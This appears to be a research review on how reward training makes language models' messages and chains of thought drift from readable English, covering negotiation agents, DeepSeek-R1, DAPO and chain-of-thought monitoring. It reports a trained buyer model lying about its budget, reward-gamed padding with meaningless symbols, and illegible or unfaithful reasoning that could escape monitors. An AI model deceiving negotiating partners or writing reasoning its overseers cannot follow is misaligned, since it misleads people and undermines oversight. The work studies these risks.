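Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of frontier-scale models learning to talk to each other with and without a reference penalty. Recent projects tend to use one set of safeguards throughout and usually have other models as judges.

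*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* is the most informative about language. Its sellers are models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, all trained against frozen buyers with the same KL penalty. Each seller writes a short message followed by a machine-readable action, and the buyer is supposed to see only the message and a running list of terms.

When the smallest seller was trained at ten times the basic learning rate, 91.6% of its messages contained fragments of the action code, and more than half began with "I appreciate". Its score still improved, mostly against a buyer from the same model family as the ones it had trained with. Neither the penalty nor the frozen buyers prevented these problems in its messages.

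The total divergence did not indicate this problem. The sloppy seller ended 0.313 nats from its starting model, while a 31-billion-parameter seller ended farther away, at 0.437 nats, and still passed all four of the study's planned checks on format and behaviour. The larger seller's changes were apparently more useful. It named specific terms in its opening message in 26.0% of negotiations before training and 99.7% afterwards. The penalty therefore allowed a large change in strategy. But it didn't prevent stock phrases, as 30.3% of this seller's messages began with the same three words.

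An agent trained with a fixed partner can still learn to lie in readable language. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer with 30 billion parameters learned to bargain with a fixed seller. The program intercepted any offer below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes. Training raised the buyer's share of the possible saving in completed deals from 24% to 84%. In one test it had $56 to spend on an item listed at $70. It opened at $10, later wrote "$30? I can go no higher", which was untrue, and got the item for $30. It also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained with, so its tactics weren't just a private code shared with its training partner. It is unknown whether people would have accepted the same claims.

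Other groups let both sides learn. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains one player to write requests and another to answer them, with a KL penalty on both, and calls the penalty's role "pivotal". Without the penalty, a player rewarded for stumping its partner could turn to meaningless requests. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models with four and eight billion parameters on negotiation and other language games, and tests them against a Gemini model. Its baselines are other self-play algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an anchor.

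Large models don't seem to drift much from talking to each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs of models with pairs of people in a game where one player describes things for the other to identify. The people shortened their descriptions and developed wording specific to their partner. The models kept using similar words, but the similarity was no greater with their actual partner than in artificial pairings with no shared history.

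Language models can invent codes when asked. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted models to create efficient languages for describing pictures, and other models often understood these languages better than people did. Models of similar design could also develop such codes independently. If reward favours a private code, a large pretrained model may therefore develop one more easily than the 2017 negotiation agents could.

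## Reasoning models trained with a weak anchor or none

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought mainly for its own use, whereas negotiation and captioning agents write for a partner. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody else has to understand the chain of thought, and developers often anchor it to human language only weakly or not at all.

These models therefore show what can happen to human-like text when reward training uses little or no anchor. They are weaker evidence about dialogue, because a negotiator's message has to explain an offer to someone who doesn't know it yet. A reasoning model already has the question and all its own notes, so it can skip steps or add nonsense without confusing a partner.

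### Why some developers dropped the penalty

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong left the KL penalty out of *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training language models to reason. They argue that training on human feedback aims to improve a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of thought can end up far from its starting point, so they consider the penalty unnecessary.

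This explains why the penalty would get in the way, but it doesn't show that the penalty served no purpose. The penalty was originally meant partly to keep text within the range that a learned reward model can judge. DAPO doesn't need it for that, because it replaces the learned reward model with a simple rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. But the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent, and that purpose is missing from the argument.

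DAPO still limits how much the model can change in one step. The usual method stops encouraging a token once its probability has grown by 20%, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. The researchers found that this held back unlikely tokens while the model's responses to some questions were becoming nearly identical. They raised the limit to 28% to encourage exploration. The limit resets at every step, so it slows drift but doesn't cap the total. A token could double its probability in three steps.

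A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, which removes the penalty, averaged 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. An earlier model of the same size, trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek with a weak penalty, scored 47%. The two training methods differ in several ways, and the DAPO researchers report what five other changes contributed but not what removing the penalty did.

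*DAPO* also reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. The earlier method gave every response equal weight in training, so each token in a long response counted for less. DAPO gives every token equal weight instead. This corrects gibberish in long wrong answers more strongly, but gibberish in a correct answer is still reinforced because the reward applies to the whole answer. *UloRL* (2025), a method for even longer chains of thought, also leaves out the penalty.

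### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek kept the penalty for its own large reasoning model, R1-Zero, but made it very weak, with a strength of 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). If a correct answer earns 1 point, the text would have to diverge from the reference model by roughly 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled that point. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run.

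DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration, so it trained R1-Zero without supervised training on worked examples and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

During training, R1-Zero came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, then surged after step 8,000. This change is easy for a reader to follow and seems to reflect a useful habit of checking earlier steps. But R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which made the text hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the starting model, which had learned from both languages. Sullivan and Koller are unsure how much of it counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too.

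For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added two anchors. The model first imitated thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. During reward training it then earned an extra reward for consistency:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

For an English question, a chain of thought in which 90% of the words are English would receive a reward of 0.9, added to the reward for its answer.

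DeepSeek tested the consistency reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the resulting text easier to read.

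Sullivan and Koller cite this result as evidence that limiting drift limits reward, but the evidence is weak. The loss was small, and it appeared in coding but not in mathematics. The full R1 model scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero. This shows that a high score didn't require mixing languages, but it doesn't show that the consistency reward had no effect on performance, because the two models' training differed in many other ways.

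The consistency reward is also a narrow test of readability. It depends only on which language the words belong to, so an English sentence that used "punk" to mean "child" would receive the maximum score.

### Is the nonsense useful?

According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) reports passages that make no sense in any language within otherwise valid reasoning by frontier models. When Jose removed these passages, the models' accuracy fell considerably, which would mean that the models were using text that people can't read.

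*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* points out a weakness in the removal test. The model doesn't normally read reasoning with pieces cut out, so its accuracy could fall even if the missing pieces carried no information. A better test would train one copy of a model on the full text and another on the text without the gibberish, then compare the two.

A bigger problem is that some of the gibberish may have come from how R1 was hosted. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies host the model, and some set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 with a different host. The test had R1 answer 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. In Jose's paper, 29.4% of the examples had scored above 7, but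 none scored above 5 in the rerun.

R1 also answered better on the second host, where 40.5% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 36.6% on the first. On the questions where the first host's text had been least legible, R1's answers were wrong 78% of the time on the first host and 48% on the second. So the gibberish seems to come mostly from a faulty set-up, and it did not help R1 do better than it could with readable text.

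Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper makes some claims it doesn't support. Jose still finds the removal results interesting, because illegible text might help a model somewhat even if readable text would help it more. Sullivan and Koller cite the original findings without mentioning this exchange.

OpenAI runs its own models, so the reports about them don't depend on outside hosts. nostalgebraist writes that on the same science questions, o3's reasoning typically starts out odd but readable and soon becomes nonsense. Sullivan and Koller quote GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Nobody has shown whether the odd words help the model in these cases.

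The *Exploring* project tried to produce useful gibberish. The researchers trained small models derived from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. In some runs they reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which rewarded the model for diverging from its reference. Many of these models solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols, which increased the divergence without affecting the answer. When the researchers reduced the chance of sampling unlikely tokens, the text often stayed fully readable despite the reward for diverging.

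In another experiment, they sampled tokens much more randomly and added a small reward for entropy. Nonsense words such as "Schedulers" appeared mid-sentence, some of them in more than one training run. Accuracy held steady or rose. The readable parts still contained every step needed for the answer, so the models had apparently learned to ignore the nonsense. Pressing a model to be brief didn't produce a compact code either. Under very tight length limits, it mostly guessed. The models were small and the problems easy, and longer training might still teach a model to use the nonsense it writes.

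### What the rewards allow

Sullivan and Koller's paper of October 2026 asks how far reward training could take a model's language. Let x be a question, z the working and y the correct answer. The expected reward is

R(π) = E[ π(y | x) ], where π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over all possible workings, so changing the working doesn't change the reward if the overall probability of the correct answer stays the same.

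In their proofs, a reward-training run is any series of models in which the expected reward never falls. An imitation run is any series in which the fit to the training data never gets worse.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that drift in a reward-training run has no upper limit. To prove it, they construct a model that always writes the working people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer, and mix it with the starting model. As the constructed model's share grows, the expected reward never falls, but the probability of every working that people might plausibly write shrinks towards zero. The drift LD is an average over what people write, so it grows without limit.

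The second theorem limits drift in imitation, but the limit can be very large because it includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of the probability that people write a text to its probability in the training data. If people write even one text a million times as often as it appears in the training data, the limit usually exceeds a million nats. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model trained by imitation stays readable.

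The training run in the first theorem's proof is also unrealistic. It jumps to a model that ordinary reward training would almost never find, because the starting model would hardly ever produce the least human-like working.

### A preference for nearby solutions

Reward training seems to favour solutions close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, some by imitation and others by reward with no KL penalty. When the copies were similarly skilled at the new task, those trained by reward had kept nearly all their other abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost many.

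The loss of other abilities depended closely on how far the trained model π had diverged from the starting model π₀, measured as KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task. In the language-model experiments, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in that loss.

A smaller experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests why. A network looked at a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Thus 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. A network trained by reward learned from its own answers, so it could keep giving the correct ones it already tended to give, while one trained by imitation had to copy whichever correct digits the labels happened to use.

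Imitation can also keep a network close to where it started. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the starting network already tended to output, imitation caused even less forgetting than reward training.

Training a model on its own outputs therefore partly anchors it, even without a penalty. This may explain why R1's language stayed mostly readable on a properly configured host. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on other tests, not readability. Their rewards were also fixed, whereas a dialogue partner that keeps learning can make a useless codeword useful.

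In their results, imitation moved the models further than reward did. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's first two theorems, even though it looks like the reverse, because the theorems concern only the largest possible drift. Sullivan and Koller accept that an imitation run can drift more than a reward-training run on the same task.

They propose that drift depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the starting model can already solve a problem some of the time, reward training makes those solutions more common and the language barely changes. If the model has to discover a new way of solving problems, nothing in the reward keeps its wording close to ordinary English, so the new solutions may contain odd language.

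### School arithmetic with small models

Sullivan and Koller tested this idea on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) that had been trained only to predict text, so that easy problems could stand in for new and difficult ones. They trained each model five times to imitate the worked solutions and five times to maximize reward, using DAPO.

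To measure how legible a model's working was, they let other models try to follow it.

1. The trained model solves a problem, writing its working and an answer.
2. A program cuts the working off at ten points, from nothing up to 90% of the text.
3. Three small chat models read each fragment without seeing the question and guess the answer.
4. The score depends on how well the guess matches the answer the trained model gave, whether or not that answer was right.

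A reader that can follow the working should guess the answer before the end. Sullivan and Koller subtracted the imitation-trained model's score from the reward-trained model's at each point and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means reward training produced less legible working. The area summarises the whole curve, so −0.24 doesn't mean a fall of 24 percentage points. The last column repeats the comparison using versions with similar accuracy.

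| Model | Correct before training (first answer, last answer) | After reward training | After imitation | Legibility difference | At similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6%, 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 2%, 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 41%, 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The first column helps show how new the task was. Before training, the models often answered a question, then invented another and answered that too. The program counted only the last answer, so Qwen, whose first answer was right in 41% of cases, could gain a great deal just by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had to learn how. After reward training, their working was the less legible of the two kinds, while Qwen's was not, as the hypothesis predicts.

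Other checks suggest that the models used their written reasoning to reach their answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with reasoning of similar length from a different question, every model became less likely to give its original answer.

The drift they found is mild. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The reward-trained Llama wrote this as "2 - 25 = 23". In another, it mistook the $100 price of grooming a dog for the price of the dog, then correctly calculated the discounted price of the grooming. Both answers earned full reward. A person would notice the slips but could still follow the calculations.

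Other explanations also fit the table. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model also differs from the others in its maker, size and final accuracy, so the difference may not be due to novelty. The measure compares reward training with imitation training, not with the model before training, so imitation could have made the working clearer instead of reward making it less clear. The reward-trained models also often restated facts from the question before calculating anything, which leaves less useful information in the first half of the text, however readable it is. The readers were models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and people might have followed the text more easily.

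Sullivan and Koller also had the five runs of each kind read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained runs understood each other less well than the imitation-trained runs did (−0.17 and −0.09), but for Qwen they understood each other better (+0.56). The Llama and Gemma results suggest that each reward-trained run drifted in its own direction, much as two Diplomacy agents trained by the same method settled on different conventions. Some of this gap is expected, though, because the imitation-trained runs all learned from the same worked solutions.

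### Must readability cost reward?

The third theorem states that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The proof starts from the best model under a given cap and mixes in a little of the perfect model, which always gives the best answer. The mixture has a higher expected reward than the best model under the cap, so its drift must exceed the cap.

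The perfect model is infinitely far from human language even if its working is in flawless English, so the important quantity is the reward a model loses under a realistic cap on that distance. A small example shows that this loss can be negligible.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever working they write. A model writes exactly the same working as people do, with the same frequencies, but makes fewer mistakes in the answer. If its error rate is e, its drift is

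LD = 0.9 × log( 0.9 / (1 − e) ) + 0.1 × log( 0.1 / e )

| Accuracy | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Each tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats. A cap of 1.1 nats would limit the reward, as the theorem requires, but only by less than one correct answer in a million, and with no change to the working.

The result also depends on the direction of LD, which is the reverse of the usual penalty. With the usual direction, a model that always gives the correct answer in this example diverges by only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Any cap above that allows a perfect score, so loosening it further can't improve the score. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the penalty that developers use.

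Sullivan and Koller reply to the objection that the drift may lie entirely in the answers by considering problems that people usually get wrong. Human reasoning on these problems mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model kept to that reasoning and still gave correct answers, it would be pairing wrong reasoning with right conclusions, and the reasoning could no longer mean what it appears to mean.

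This is a good argument that a model has to change its working to solve such problems, but the new working isn't necessarily hard to read. Suppose people find a valid solution once in a thousand attempts, and a model writes solutions like theirs 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.6 nats, even though a person might have written any of its solutions. Unusual reasoning raises LD whether or not people can understand it. R1-Zero's frequent use of "wait" raised its divergence in the same harmless way, and the models rewarded for diverging added symbols after a readable solution.

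Readability and reward may still conflict in practice, for instance if a private shorthand lets a model fit more reasoning into a limited space. Testing this would require training models at several levels of readability and comparing their scores. Sullivan and Koller haven't tested the third theorem empirically but plan to do so in a later version. DeepSeek's slight loss in coding comes closest to measuring a conflict between readability and reward, but in the translation game, anchored agents scored higher.

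### Can anyone still monitor the text?

The answer matters to developers because they read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review by AI agents. As the title indicates, OpenAI is reassured that models have trouble controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with little control would find it hard to hide a plan there deliberately. But reward training can make a model's language drift without the model controlling its reasoning or trying to hide anything.

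Some researchers doubt that even readable reasoning can be trusted. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that reward training probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought, meaning ones that reflect how the model reached its answer. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago said there is no guarantee that a chain of thought "has to be meaningful in any sense". An anchor to human language wouldn't solve this problem, because a model could still write a clear, conventional explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

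The reader of a model's reasoning will often be another model, probably a weaker one. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* predicts that developers will use small models as monitors to save money, which works only if those models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. Sullivan and Koller warn that even a monitor trained on the same data may not be able to follow it, because their reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma had trouble reading one another's output.
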